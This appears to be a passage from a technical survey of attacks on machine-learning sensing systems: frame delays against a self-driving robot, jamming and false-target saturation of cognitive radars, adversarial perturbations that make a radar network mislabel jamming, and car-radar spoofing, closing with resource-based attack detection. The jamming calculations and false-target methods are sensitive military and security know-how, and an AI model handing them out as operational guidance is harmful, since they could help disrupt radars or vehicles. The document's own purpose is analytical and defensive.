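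The table shows the attacks most relevant to timing. Steering deviation is the average difference from normal steering, in the units of the vehicle's steering signal.

| Attack | Processing time | Frame rate | Steering deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.018 |
| Delayed frames | +1,317% | −75% | 0.067 |
| Dropped frames | +25% | −75% | 0.083 |
| Pixel changes computed on the vehicle | +3,360% | −69% | 0.419 |
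| Lane lines projected onto the road | −6.5% | +4% | 0.274 |

Nguyen and colleagues delayed and dropped frames in software to imitate an attack on the network connection. Other tests imitated an intruder who alters camera pictures or steering commands in transit, which hardly changed the timing. None of these tests used an energy-latency attack on the model.

The slowdown behind the 3,360% figure came from calculating the attack on the vehicle's own processor. The attack used PGD, a standard method for finding pixel changes that make a network give a wrong answer, and ran ten rounds of computation on every third frame. An attacker who can run code on that processor could slow it with any other demanding program. The projected lane lines were the only attack in the study that reached the camera from outside, and they changed the steering without slowing the network.

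Delayed frames increased by an average of 1,317%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1,104% to +3,738%, so the average means little. Oddly, Nguyen and colleagues still mark the increase as highly significant. The fall in frame rate is much more consistent.

Losing three quarters of its frames hardly affected the robot's steering, but this result would not apply to a faster vehicle. At a quarter of the normal rate of 30 frames per second, frames arrive about 0.13 seconds apart. The robot moves at most 27 centimetres in that time, whereas a car at 20 metres per second moves 2.7 metres. The researchers also did not count collisions or lane departures.

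In 2.1% of trials, dropped frames caused a timeout that triggered the vehicle's emergency procedure, a fallback that overrides normal driving when data is late. Ten runs could not produce this percentage, so it must refer to a larger set of trials. The attacks also affected timing and steering in different combinations, which a monitor might use to tell the attacks apart.

### Public evidence from road vehicles

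Gu and colleagues' survey of September 2026 lists 13 latency attacks on perception, including both projector attacks, and notes that none was a full on-road deployment. The public evidence discussed here includes no case of someone using such an attack on a car in traffic, but that does not prove it has never happened. To find out whether a projected pattern made a car brake late, investigators would need the car's camera images and processing times, which outsiders rarely get to see.

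The simulations also cannot show how long a production car waits for a late result, or whether it then slows down, relies on another sensor or hands control to the driver. They used open driving platforms or research controllers, and Gu and colleagues note that few studies report the deadline or what the system does after missing it. Without knowing how a particular car handles late results, an outsider cannot tell whether a delay of 0.9 seconds would make it crash, stop or carry on as normal.

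## Jamming a radar that learns

Unlike a camera, which only receives light, a radar transmits a radio signal and detects the echo, so anyone in its beam can pick up the signal and transmit on the same frequency. Armed forces have jammed radars since the Second World War, long before radars used neural networks. A radar's use of machine learning creates a new vulnerability only if it lets an attacker do something that a more powerful jammer or faster electronics would not.

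### How a radar measures range and speed

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If an echo returns after a time t, the wave has covered the distance twice, so the range is

R = c × t / 2

An echo that arrives after 667 microseconds comes from an object 100 kilometres away.

Speed comes from the Doppler effect. An approaching object squeezes the reflected waves together and raises their frequency by

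f_d = 2v / λ

where v is the speed towards the radar and λ the wavelength. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, so an aircraft approaching at 300 metres per second raises the frequency by 20 kilohertz, or two parts in a million. The radar measures this small shift by comparing the phases of echoes from successive pulses.

A long pulse carries more energy than a short one but makes it harder to separate objects at similar ranges. With a 20-microsecond pulse, the echoes of two aircraft less than 3 kilometres apart in range overlap. Many radars therefore sweep the frequency during the pulse and compare what they receive with a stored copy of the pulse. This step, called matched filtering, compresses each echo into a narrow peak. A 10-megahertz sweep lets the radar separate objects 15 metres apart.

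The filter leaves random noise spread out because the noise does not match its copy of the radar's pulse. But if a jammer records the pulse and plays it back after a delay, the recording matches, and the radar detects a target that does not exist. Modern jammers store pulses for this purpose in a digital radio-frequency memory.

### The cognitive radar's cycle

A conventional radar follows a largely fixed programme, while a cognitive radar keeps adjusting its own. It repeats four steps:

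1. It senses its surroundings, including echoes, clutter and interference.
2. It estimates where the targets are and how uncertain each estimate is, often with a Kalman filter.
3. It chooses the next transmission.
4. It transmits, observes the result and starts again.

If an aircraft turns sharply, for example, the radar's estimate of its position becomes less certain, and the radar may point its beam at that aircraft more often. According to *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020), such a radar adjusts settings including its waveform, its antenna aperture, how long it spends on each target and how often it returns to that target. The paper treats the radar as maximising a utility function, a numerical score of its performance, within limits such as the time available.

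None of this requires machine learning, since a fixed formula can make the choice. Learning can enter in three places:

- **Choosing the waveform or frequency.** Reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, can find transmissions that avoid interference.
- **Recognising the type of jamming.** A neural network labels the interference, and the label helps the radar choose a countermeasure, as *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) explains.
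- **Classifying targets.** Another network may decide whether an echo comes from an airliner, a drone or a decoy.

An attack on one of these need not affect the others. A radar that picks frequencies at random may still use a network to recognise jamming.

### Why ordinary jamming needs no machine learning

The radar's signal spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance on each trip, so the echo that reaches the radar falls with the fourth power of range. A jammer's signal makes only one trip, so it falls with the square. Cai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, model jamming with these same two relationships.

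For a jammer carried by the target itself, the standard radar equations give

jammer / echo = (P_J × G_J) / (P_R × G_R) × 4πR² / σ

where P_J and P_R are the powers of the jammer and the radar, G_J and G_R say how strongly their antennas concentrate power towards each other, and σ is the target's radar cross-section, the area it effectively presents to the radar.

*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 10-kilowatt radar with an antenna gain of 1,000 and a 1-kilowatt jammer 100 kilometres away. If the jammer radiates equally in all directions and the aircraft carrying it has a radar cross-section of 10 square metres, the jamming arrives about 1.3 million times as strong as the echo. A matched filter for the 20-microsecond pulse above strengthens the echo relative to noise by a factor of up to 200, which still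 leaves the jamming about 6,300 times as strong. With the same filter, the signal from a one-watt jammer would still be about six times as strong as the echo.

A shorter distance helps the radar. At half the distance, the echo is 16 times as strong but the jamming is only 4 times as strong, so the ratio of jamming to echo falls to a quarter. The one-watt jammer would lose its advantage at about 40 kilometres, and the 1-kilowatt jammer at about 1.3 kilometres.

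These figures assume that the jammer is in the radar's main beam and puts all its power into the band the radar is using. Liu, Pu and colleagues call main-beam jamming a critical threat, partly because methods for separating the jamming from the radar's echo fail when both arrive from nearly the same direction. Changing frequency is therefore one of the radar's main defences.

### Ten frequency bands

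Suppose a radar sends 1,000 pulses per second, each in one of ten bands. A jammer with a fixed amount of power can spread noise over all ten bands, which affects every pulse but puts only a tenth of the power in each band. It can instead put all its power into one band chosen at random, which hits about 100 pulses per second. If it predicts the band correctly 60% of the time, it hits 600 pulses per second with the same power.

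Which of these works best depends on how strong the jammer is. Cai and colleagues calculate the probability of detecting a target as

P_detect = P_fa^(1 / (1 + SINR))

where P_fa is the probability of a false alarm and SINR is the power of the echo divided by that of interference and noise together. The table applies this formula to a single pulse, with a false-alarm probability of one in a million and an echo 50 times as strong as the receiver's noise. Without jamming, the radar would detect the target 76% of the time.

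| Jammer's strength in one band, compared with the echo | Noise over all ten bands | Random band | Predicts 60% correctly | Predicts 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.1% | 69% | 31% | 8% |
| Equal | 23% | 69% | 31% | 8% |
| One fifth | 59% | 69% | 35% | 15% |

The strong jammer does best by spreading its noise and gains nothing from prediction. The weak jammer cuts detection from 59% to 15% if it predicts 90% of the radar's choices. Real radars combine many pulses, so these percentages are not the chances of finding a target in a whole scan. Prediction is therefore most useful to a jammer that is short of power, such as one on a small drone.

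A jammer can also listen first and then transmit on the frequency it detects. According to Liu, Pu and colleagues, modern jammers can detect a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds. A jammer on the target that responds in 50 nanoseconds can cover 98% of a 3-microsecond pulse, although retuning the transmitter may take longer than 50 nanoseconds. If the jammer is 10 kilometres behind the target, its signal reaches the radar 67 microseconds after the echo, so it has to predict the band or spread its noise across several bands.

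Some radars therefore change frequency within a pulse. In one example from Liu, Pu and colleagues, the four parts of a pulse use frequencies labelled 6, 14, 14 and 22 megahertz. The jammer transmits on 6, 6, 14 and 14, so it hits only the first and third parts.

### Inferring the radar's objective from its responses

An attacker who knew what a cognitive radar was maximising could predict how it would respond to a new situation. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) proposed finding this out with a test of revealed preference, a method from microeconomics. Economists use it to check whether any consistent set of preferences explains what a shopper buys at different prices.

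For a radar, the target's manoeuvres play the part of prices, and the radar's precision in each direction of movement plays the part of quantities. The attacker makes a series of manoeuvres, called probes, and estimates the radar's precision from its transmissions. If the radar is maximising a utility u, its response β_k to probe α_k is

β_k = the β that maximises u(β), subject to α_k · β ≤ 1

where α_k · β is the total cost and 1 the budget.

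Take two probes, (2, 1) and (1, 2). The table shows three radars that each spend their whole budget on both.

| | Response to (2, 1) | Response to (1, 2) | Cost of each response at the other's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.1) | 1.7 |
| Radar B | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| Radar C | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.1 |

Radar B's choices are inconsistent. At the first prices it chose its first response, although the second would have left some of its budget unspent, and at the second prices it did the reverse. No utility that rises with precision can explain both choices. Radar A's choices are consistent because each response was over budget when it chose the other. Radar C's choices are also consistent, but only just.

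With more probes, the attacker looks for numbers u_t and λ_t > 0, one pair per probe, that satisfy

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × α_t · (β_s − β_t)

for every pair of probes s and t. Afriat's theorem, a result from 1967, states that such numbers exist exactly when some utility that rises with precision explains all the responses. A computer can check this quickly, because the inequalities are linear. Each solution also yields a possible utility function:

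u(β) = the smallest value of u_t + λ_t × α_t · (β − β_t) over all probes t

The attacker therefore gets a set of possible objectives rather than a single one. After only a few probes, many different behaviours would pass the test.

The attacker's measurements of the responses are also noisy. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) describes a version of the test that finds the smallest adjustment needed to make the measurements consistent. If measurement noise could plausibly explain an adjustment of that size, the attacker concludes that the radar is maximising something.

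This takes a lot of knowledge and time. The version that recovers the radar's utility requires the attacker to know the radar's budget. Each manoeuvre must also last long enough for the radar's tracking accuracy to settle. If that took ten seconds, 50 manoeuvres would take more than eight minutes. Even an attacker who knew the radar's objective might not be able to predict its next frequency, because a radar can choose its waveform to suit the target and still hop between bands at random.

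Other researchers have tried to learn about a radar faster or to use what they learn. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated target learned a radar's objective while the radar chased it. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) cites work on interference designed to force a radar to change its waveform.

### Hiding the objective by acting slightly suboptimally

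A radar can make the test less informative by responding a little worse than it could. Suppose Radar A's responses are best for its real objective. If it responded like Radar C instead, it would still look consistent, but only narrowly, so the attacker could be much less confident about what it was maximising.

In *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021) treat hiding the radar's strategy as an optimisation problem. The radar first calculates its best responses, then looks for the smallest changes to them that leave its true utility close to failing the attacker's test. In a 2022 paper, the same researchers extended the method to noisy measurements and reported that giving up a little performance largely hides the strategy.

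The simulations in the 2021 paper used 50 random probes and two utilities, β₁ + β₂ and β₁² + β₂², where β₁ and β₂ are the radar's precision in two directions. Masking the second utility required changes about ten times smaller than masking the first. This is a limited test, because both utilities have the same best response, which is to put all the precision into whichever direction requires fewer resources for it. An attacker who saw only the best responses could not have told the two utilities apart, even without masking.

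Both papers are also inconsistent about the setting that controls the amount of masking. The 2021 paper first links a smaller value to stronger masking and a greater loss of performance, then describes its results the other way round. The 2022 paper's explanation of the setting is the opposite of what its formula implies. These errors don't invalidate the principle, but they make it hard to tell how much a given degree of masking reduces performance.

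The radar also needs information about the attacker's probes and, in the noisy version, the statistics of his measurement errors. The method assumes that he does not know about the masking, and the 2021 paper leaves open what happens if he does.

### Making a network mislabel the jamming

The second attack on learning targets the network that recognises jamming. The jammer keeps transmitting its usual deceptive signal but adds a small perturbation that makes the network mislabel the signal. The radar may then choose the wrong countermeasure.

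Xing, Dai and colleagues tested this on simulated signals in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026). They generated 1,000 examples of each of ten types of jamming, including dense false targets, noise and mixtures of several types. Their nine networks included convolutional ones, which look for local patterns, recurrent ones, which process the signal step by step, and transformers, which compare all parts of the signal with one another. Without the attack, every network labelled more than 98% of the test signals correctly.

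The attacker in this study knows the form of the radar network's input but not the network's design or parameters, so he computes the perturbation on a substitute network and hopes that it also works on the radar's. To make that more likely, the method cuts each signal at random points into three segments, shifts each segment slightly in time, and then either adds noise to it or rotates its phase. It averages the substitute network's response over ten such copies and adjusts the perturbation to increase the error. After 20 rounds, the perturbation has changed no value by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

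On average, the perturbations made a network other than the substitute mislabel the input in 67.0% of cases, compared with 56.7% for the best earlier method. The table shows how this rate varied with the kinds of network involved.

| Substitute network | Attacked network | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 63% | 77% |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 34% | 53% |
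| Recurrent | Convolutional | 59% | 60% |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 37% | 43% |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 51% | 67% |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 60% | 71% |

In these figures, any wrong label counts as a success. A wrong label harms the radar only if it leads to a worse countermeasure, and two kinds of false-target jamming may well require the same one. The study does not measure whether the radar lost or misidentified any targets because of the wrong labels.

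The researchers simulated delays, phase changes and noise in software rather than transmitting over the air. The perturbation still worked on all 256 samples at every delay and phase change they tried, but they had selected those samples because the attack already worked on them. The result therefore shows only that these distortions do not undo a successful attack. The simulation left out ground reflections and the more complicated Doppler effects of fast platforms.

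They also passed one type of jamming, dense false targets, through a simulated matched filter. The perturbation did not weaken the main false peak, but it raised the background noise by 5.8 decibels, almost fourfold. They call this rise minor and say it stays within the tolerance of the radar's detector, which adjusts its threshold to the background, but they report no test with such a detector. Such a rise could hide weak targets, which might suit the attacker, but it could also reveal that something unusual is happening.

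Better neural networks may reduce the risk. *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2025) reports a neural network that still recognised about 95% of jamming signals under one such attack when the signals were fairly strong. Its accuracy fell as the perturbation grew, and the study concerns communication networks, not radar.

Target classifiers face a similar threat. Xing, Dai and colleagues cite earlier attacks on networks that recognise targets from range profiles and radar images.

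### Lost sensing without extra computation

These attacks can all succeed without making the radar compute more. Noise hides echoes, jamming a predicted frequency disrupts the pulses sent on it, and perturbing a signal changes its label. If a recognition network always performs the same operations on a signal of fixed length, a wrong label takes as much time and energy to produce as a right one. Jamming can even reduce the radar's computation, because the radar has fewer targets to track when an aircraft is hidden.

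These attacks target sensing and, when they change a label, integrity. They can make the radar unavailable, in that its operator can no longer tell where the aircraft are, but they are not energy-latency attacks. As a separate effect, a jammer that creates many false targets may also increase the radar's workload.

### Radars that learn to avoid the jammer

Learning can also help the radar, because a jammer may be predictable too. Suppose the radar has five bands, and the jammer will target them next with probabilities of 60, 20, 10, 7 and 3%. A radar that hops at random is jammed 20% of the time. If it avoids only the likeliest band and chooses at random among the others, the rate falls to 10%. If it always uses the least likely band, the rate falls to 3%.

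Ak and Brüggenwirth (2019), in *Avoiding Jammers*, trained simulated radars to follow both strategies. The radar first listened for up to 300,000 time slots without transmitting, to learn how the jammer hopped. Both strategies did better than random hopping, and their advantage grew as the jammer became more predictable. When the jammer was predictable enough, a radar that had five bands and avoided the one most likely to be jammed did better than a radar that hopped at random among nine.

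If the radar always chooses the band least likely to be jammed, its choice follows from the jammer's last one, so a jammer that worked out the rule could hit every pulse. Ak and Brüggenwirth used a jammer that did not adapt to the radar, and they assumed that the jammer's pattern stayed the same for much longer than the training took.

Liu, Pu and colleagues designed a radar to learn faster. It divides each pulse into four parts and chooses one of three frequencies for each, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. After every pulse, it identifies the frequencies the jammer used and calculates how well all 81 combinations would have done, not just the one it tried. It is then less likely to choose combinations that would have done badly.

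Their opponent-aware method also keeps a record of what the jammer did after each sequence of recent pulses and uses it to predict the jammer's next move. The table shows roughly how many pulses each method needed before the echo was consistently twice as strong as the interference and noise together. A dash means the method did not achieve this. The times assume the simulated rate of 1,000 pulses per second. The deep Q-network (DQN) is a common form of reinforcement learning.

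| Jammer's behaviour | DQN | Learns about all 81 combinations | Also predicts the jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities for every pulse | 40,000 (40 s) | 1,500 (1.5 s) | 8 (0.008 s) |
| Fixed rule based on the last two pulses | 200,000 (3 min 20 s) | – | 1,200 (1.2 s) |
| Rule based on the last two pulses, plus chance | 1.2 million (20 min) | – | 2,200 (2.2 s) |

The difference could determine whether the method is useful, since an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second covers 360 kilometres in 20 minutes and less than 700 metres in 2.2 seconds. The eight-pulse result is less impressive than it looks, because the jammer in that test never used the third frequency, so the radar only had to find that frequency and stay on it.

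The opponent-aware method assumes that the jammer follows one fixed rule based on recent pulses. If the jammer changed its rule every second, the radar's record would be out of date before it became useful. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated results. If each side has 81 options, there are 81⁴, or about 43 million, possible two-pulse histories. The guarantee then places no useful limit on the average loss, by the published formula, until after roughly 760 million pulses, or almost nine days. The simulated radar probably learned faster because the same few histories kept recurring.

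Learning can also help before any jamming starts. Cai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide where to place radars when the jammers' positions are known. Their method covered roughly as much of the area as the usual search algorithms and was about 7,000 times faster.

### What the jammer must know and how fast it must react

A jammer that spreads noise across the radar's bands needs to know only which bands the radar can use. One that follows the radar's frequency needs fast electronics more than knowledge of the radar. To predict the next band, a jammer has to observe earlier pulses, find a pattern and act on it before the next pulse. At 1,000 pulses per second, that leaves about a millisecond. If the radar chooses its bands truly at random, there is no pattern to find.

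Fooling the recognition network takes much longer. Xing, Dai and colleagues needed 0.80 seconds to compute a perturbation for one signal, and a radar sending 1,000 pulses a second sends 800 in that time. They concede that electronic warfare can require a response within microseconds. An attacker might compute perturbations in advance for expected waveforms, but a radar that keeps changing its waveform would make that difficult. A universal perturbation, which works on many signals, would be more practical, but they did not test one.

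The attacker also needs realistic data to train his substitute network. In the experiment, the substitute and the attacked network appear to have learned from the same simulated signals. An attacker in the field would have to guess which types of jamming the enemy's network was trained to recognise and how the receiver alters the signal. He cannot see the label the network assigns, so he would have to judge success from changes in the radar's behaviour, which may have other causes.

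The defence results depend on simulation as much as the attack results do. Liu, Pu and colleagues modelled the transmitted signals in detail, but they also wrote the rules their jammers followed. Xing, Dai and colleagues say they used simulated signals because real military data is classified, so armed forces may have test results that outsiders cannot see. Xing, Dai and colleagues plan to test their attack on software-defined radios, which would show whether the perturbation still works after passing through a real transmitter and receiver.

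## Exhausting a radar's time and processing with false targets

A false target misleads a radar and also gives it extra work, because the radar has to process and check the target before rejecting it. Flooding a radar with false targets is therefore the established jamming method closest to an energy-latency attack. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues suggested a more specific attack, which would require a signal that makes the radar's neural network itself too slow.

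### Which stages take longer when there are more detections

For every batch of pulses, a radar takes a fixed number of samples of the received signal. Matched filters and Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, turn these samples into a grid with one cell for each combination of range and speed. The number of operations depends on the size of the grid, so this processing takes the same time whether the sky is empty or crowded.

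A detector then compares each cell with a threshold. The usual kind, a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector, sets the threshold from the noise in neighbouring cells. It checks every cell whether or not there is a target in it, so the amount of computation is fixed here too. The computation in later steps depends on how many cells exceed the threshold.

| Stage | What determines its cost |
|---|---|
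| Sampling, filtering, Fourier transforms | Size of the grid (fixed) |
| CFAR detection | Size of the grid (fixed) |
| Grouping detections into objects | Number of detections |
| Matching detections to tracks | Number of detections × number of tracks |
| Updating tracks | Number of tracks |
| Classifying targets with a fixed-size network | Number of targets it has to classify |
| Checking and following targets with the beam | Number of possible targets and tracks |

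Updating false tracks adds little computation compared with the radar's fixed stages. A Fourier transform of a grid of 1,024 by 256 cells takes about 9.4 million multiplications. Updating one track with a Kalman filter that estimates position and speed in two dimensions takes about 350, so 1,000 false tracks would add less than 4% to the transform's total. Matching detections to tracks is more vulnerable to false targets. With 1,000 of each, the Hungarian algorithm could need on the order of a billion steps, though radars usually avoid most of this work by comparing each track only with detections near its predicted position.

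Making false targets very dense can also weaken the attack. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks on car radars, points out that the common type of CFAR detector often misses objects that are close together or surrounded by clutter. The false targets may therefore hide one another, leaving less work for later processing stages.

### How a repeater creates many targets from one pulse

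A jammer that replays the radar's pulse can send back several copies, each with its own delay. Xing and colleagues write the result as

x[n] = Σ A_i × s[n − τ_i] × e^(jφ_i)

where s is the radar's pulse, n the sample number, and A_i, τ_i and φ_i the strength, delay and phase shift of copy i. Each extra 10 microseconds of delay moves a false target 1.5 kilometres further away, so ten copies 10 microseconds apart look like a line of ten aircraft. *AWSPNet* (2025), a paper on recognising jamming, describes versions that spread the false targets over range, speed or both.

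*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) explains that creating false targets takes less power than hiding a real target in noise, because each copy of the radar's signal only has to exceed the detection threshold. Against a radar that measures speed, the copies also have to keep a consistent phase from pulse to pulse. Otherwise their energy spreads over many speeds and the attack fails.

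Calatrava and colleagues write that the extra computation can overwhelm a radar's processing and cause "significant delays". This is plausible for an old or small processor, but they give no figures, and the 2003 paper they cite for it is about the spectrum of a different kind of jamming signal.

### Filling the antenna's schedule

A radar may run out of antenna time before it runs out of processing time. A radar that steers its beam electronically can interrupt its search to point at a possible target and check it. The time it spends pointing in one direction is called a dwell. In the design described in *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2026), a target becomes a track once the radar has detected it in three of four consecutive scans. The track then receives its own share of antenna time in every cycle.

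*Dynamic Adaptive Resource Scheduling for Phased Array Radar* (2024) gives the basic limit as

Σ Δt_k ≤ t_SI

where Δt_k is the length of dwell k and t_SI the length of the scheduling interval. If each confirmation takes 5 milliseconds, or five pulses at 1,000 pulses per second, 200 confirmations per second fill the schedule and leave no time for searching or tracking. A radar that reserves 30% of its time for confirmations can make only 60 per second. (Some radars gain capacity by fitting other tasks into the wait between a pulse and its echo.)

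However, one dwell covers every range along the beam. If a jammer creates 200 false targets in its own direction, the radar can check them all in one 5-millisecond dwell. The table shows the antenna time needed for one check per target and for one check per direction. A radar with a beam 2 degrees wide has 180 directions to search.

| False targets per second | Directions | One check per target | One check per direction |
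|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 1 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| 200 | 180 | 100% | 90% |

To fill the schedule of a radar that combines its checks, the attacker needs false targets in many directions. Several drones could each carry a repeater. A single jammer can also transmit while the beam points elsewhere, because every antenna picks up some signal from the side, but it must then synchronise its transmissions with the radar's scan. If the antenna were 1,000 times less sensitive in the jammer's direction, the signal from the 1-kilowatt jammer in the previous section's example would still be about 1,300 times as strong as the echo, down from 1.3 million times. However, many radars use a small extra antenna to recognise and reject signals that arrive from the side.

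### What an overloaded radar drops

Radar engineers have long designed for overload, since a group of real aircraft can cause it just as false targets can. *Performance Improvement of Time-Balance Radar Schedulers Through Decision Policies* (2017) describes radar tasks as competing for time, energy and computation. *Multifunction Cognitive Radar Task Scheduling Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that a radar may delay or drop some tasks when they need more than it has.

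*Quality of Service Based Radar Resource Management for Navigation and Positioning* (2023) describes a typical scheduling rule. Each task has a due time and a priority. If any tasks are overdue, the radar runs the one with the highest priority. Otherwise it runs the task that is due next.

This works well while the radar has time to spare. When there are too many false targets, some confirmations are always overdue. If they rank above searching, the radar stops searching. If searching ranks higher, the radar keeps finding possible targets it has no time to confirm. The 2017 paper describes a scheduler that adapts its priorities so the radar completes its search even when it has too many targets to track.

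Suppose false targets trigger 250 confirmation checks per second and the radar can make 200. After ten seconds, 500 checks are waiting. If the radar handles them in order, a real aircraft that appears at that point waits 2.5 seconds for its first check. At 300 metres per second, it flies 750 metres in that time. A radar that discards old checks avoids the growing queue, but it may discard the check for the real aircraft.

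### What a learned scheduler changes

Finding the best schedule is computationally hard (NP-hard), and exact methods can take much longer with each added task. If a radar always computed the best schedule, an attacker could use false targets to slow its processor. Simple priority rules avoid this, and a learned scheduler can too.

*Quality of service based radar resource management using deep reinforcement learning* (2020) is about dividing a radar's resources to maximise their total usefulness. According to the paper, the classical solutions are too slow for real-time use, and a learned one runs considerably faster. Lu and colleagues compare two learned designs. In one, a network sets the dwell for one target at a time, so the delay grows with the number of targets unless several copies of the network run in parallel. In the other, a network sets all the dwells in one pass, which takes the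 same number of operations however many targets are real.

An attacker could still make such a scheduler waste antenna time. In the model of Lu and colleagues, a radar can follow at most K targets, and new ones wait in order of arrival until a track ends. If K is 20, then 20 convincing false targets that arrive first can keep a real aircraft waiting, without slowing any computer. Distant false targets might also take up a large share of the tracking time, because echoes weaken so quickly with range that a target twice as far away needs a dwell 16 times as long for the same accuracy.

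In simulations, the scheduler gave more time to the targets that needed it and kept total tracking time within its limit. But Lu and colleagues set the false-alarm probability to one in 1,000 to keep false tracks rare, so their results do not show how the scheduler would perform with many false tracks.

### Whether a crafted signal could stall the learned parts

Against a network of fixed size, a crafted signal could at most reduce the number of zeros in the calculations, which some chips skip to save energy, as with image classifiers. That would add little to the radar's energy use. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses per second, each lasting 20 microseconds at 10 kilowatts, transmits 200 watts on average. If its networks run on a 50-watt processor and a crafted signal raises the processor's power use by 3%, the radar uses an extra 1.5 watts.

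An early-exit classifier would be more vulnerable. Suppose it takes 0.5 milliseconds to classify an easy target and 2 milliseconds to classify a hard one. Then 500 ordinary false targets per second would occupy a quarter of its time. If a sponge attack made all 500 hard to classify, they would occupy all of it. The attacker would need to know the classifier well enough to craft such signals, and the signals would still have to slow it down after the radar had filtered them.

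No one appears to have published an experiment measuring an energy-latency attack on a cognitive radar. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues survey white-box attacks on hardware that skips zeros, adaptive networks, language models and object detectors. Raptis and Stratigopoulos divide earlier sponge attacks into four groups, none of which concerns radar. Xing and colleagues target radar networks with a jamming attack, but they measured wrong labels, not running time.

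The 2020 suggestion, taken literally, remains untested and is unlikely to work against networks of fixed size. Saturating a radar with false targets is a more credible threat, but it predates neural networks and mainly exploits the limited time of the antenna and tracker.

### Automotive radar

False targets cannot use up a car radar's antenna time, because the radar does not point a beam at each possible target. It typically looks a few hundred metres ahead and sends the same series of signals in every cycle, whether or not it has detected anything. Hunt and colleagues describe a typical cycle of 256 chirps, which are short signals of rising frequency, followed by Fourier transforms, CFAR detection and a step that groups nearby detections into objects. They put the maximum rate at 33 cycles per second, which leaves about 30 milliseconds for each.

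Only the grouping and the steps after it take longer when there are more detections. The simplest form of grouping compares every detection with every other, so a thousand detections would require about a million comparisons per cycle, which is probably manageable. Ten thousand would require about 100 million, which could be too much for a small radar chip.

The published attacks try to change what the radar detects:

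- *Who is in Control?* (2020) reports field tests on an autonomous-vehicle testbed that added false obstacles or changed the apparent positions of real ones.
- Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used one rogue radar to imitate a vehicle ahead that braked sharply or accelerated.
- *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars that created several moving objects and used noise to hide real ones.

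According to the 2025 survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, many such attacks require detailed knowledge of the victim's radar. MadRadar instead works out the radar's timing and frequencies by listening to it for about six cycles, or 0.2 seconds at the maximum rate. It can add a false object, or hide a real one by surrounding it with clutter that raises the radar's constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection threshold. Doing both at once makes an object appear to move. In one road test, the victim's radar detected the attacking car as approaching when it was driving away.

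Hunt and colleagues built the attacker and the victim from 1.5 gigahertz software-defined radios because equipment for car radar's 76 to 81 gigahertz band was too expensive. The attack ran in real time, but they recorded the victim's signals and processed them afterwards, so the experiment could not show whether the attack slowed the victim's processing. The main results of the other three experiments are also about the objects the radar detected, not its processing time. A false object that makes a car brake hard is dangerous even if it doesn't slow the radar.

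### An experiment that would test the claim

A convincing test would need a radar that can run out of both antenna time and processing time. Researchers could connect a simulated antenna and sky to a real embedded processor running the whole processing chain, including a learned jamming recogniser, target classifier and scheduler. The simulated radar might send 1,000 pulses per second and track 20 real aircraft while new ones arrive. It should have the same limits on tracks and dwells as an operational radar.

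The researchers would then feed four signals into the receiver:

- ordinary echoes
- echoes with noise jamming
- echoes with 10, 100 or 1,000 replayed copies of each pulse
- the same copies at the same strength, with small changes computed to make the learned parts run for as long as possible

For each signal, they would record how much time and energy each stage used, including in the slowest 1% of cycles. They would also count missed deadlines and delayed or dropped tasks, and measure how many real aircraft the radar lost and how long it took to confirm new ones.

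Jamming can make the radar lose a track by hiding the aircraft, using up antenna time or delaying the processor. To isolate the effect of the processor's delay, the researchers could repeat each run with a simulation that pauses while the processor works. If the radar loses a track only in the real-time run, slow processing is probably the cause. The 2020 suggestion would gain support if the crafted copies caused more of these losses than the unaltered ones.

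## Detecting an attack from the resources a system uses

An energy-latency attack can leave every answer correct, so the extra energy, time or work may be its only trace. Devices can measure all three while they run, but ordinary inputs also differ in how much they require, so a high reading alone is not enough to identify an attack.

### Signals a device can monitor

The table lists ten signals, where a device can read them, and roughly how soon each would change once an attack began.

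| Signal | Where to read it | Responds within | Could reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery discharge | Battery indicator | Minutes to hours | A large, lasting drain | Small or short drains |
| Power | Current and voltage sensors | A second or less | Long outputs, heavy computation | Changes smaller than those from the screen or radio |
| Temperature | Sensors on the chip | Seconds to minutes | Sustained heavy load | Short attacks |
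| Processor load | Operating system | About a second | Long outputs, hidden loops | Attacks that only reduce the number of zeros |
| Time per inference | Timer around each stage | One inference | NMS floods, late exits, long outputs | Extra energy without extra time |
| Activation density | Inside the network | One inference | Sponge images, sponge poisoning | Slow steps outside the network |
| Early-exit depth | Exit logic | Several inferences | Inputs that avoid early exits | Slow steps after the network |
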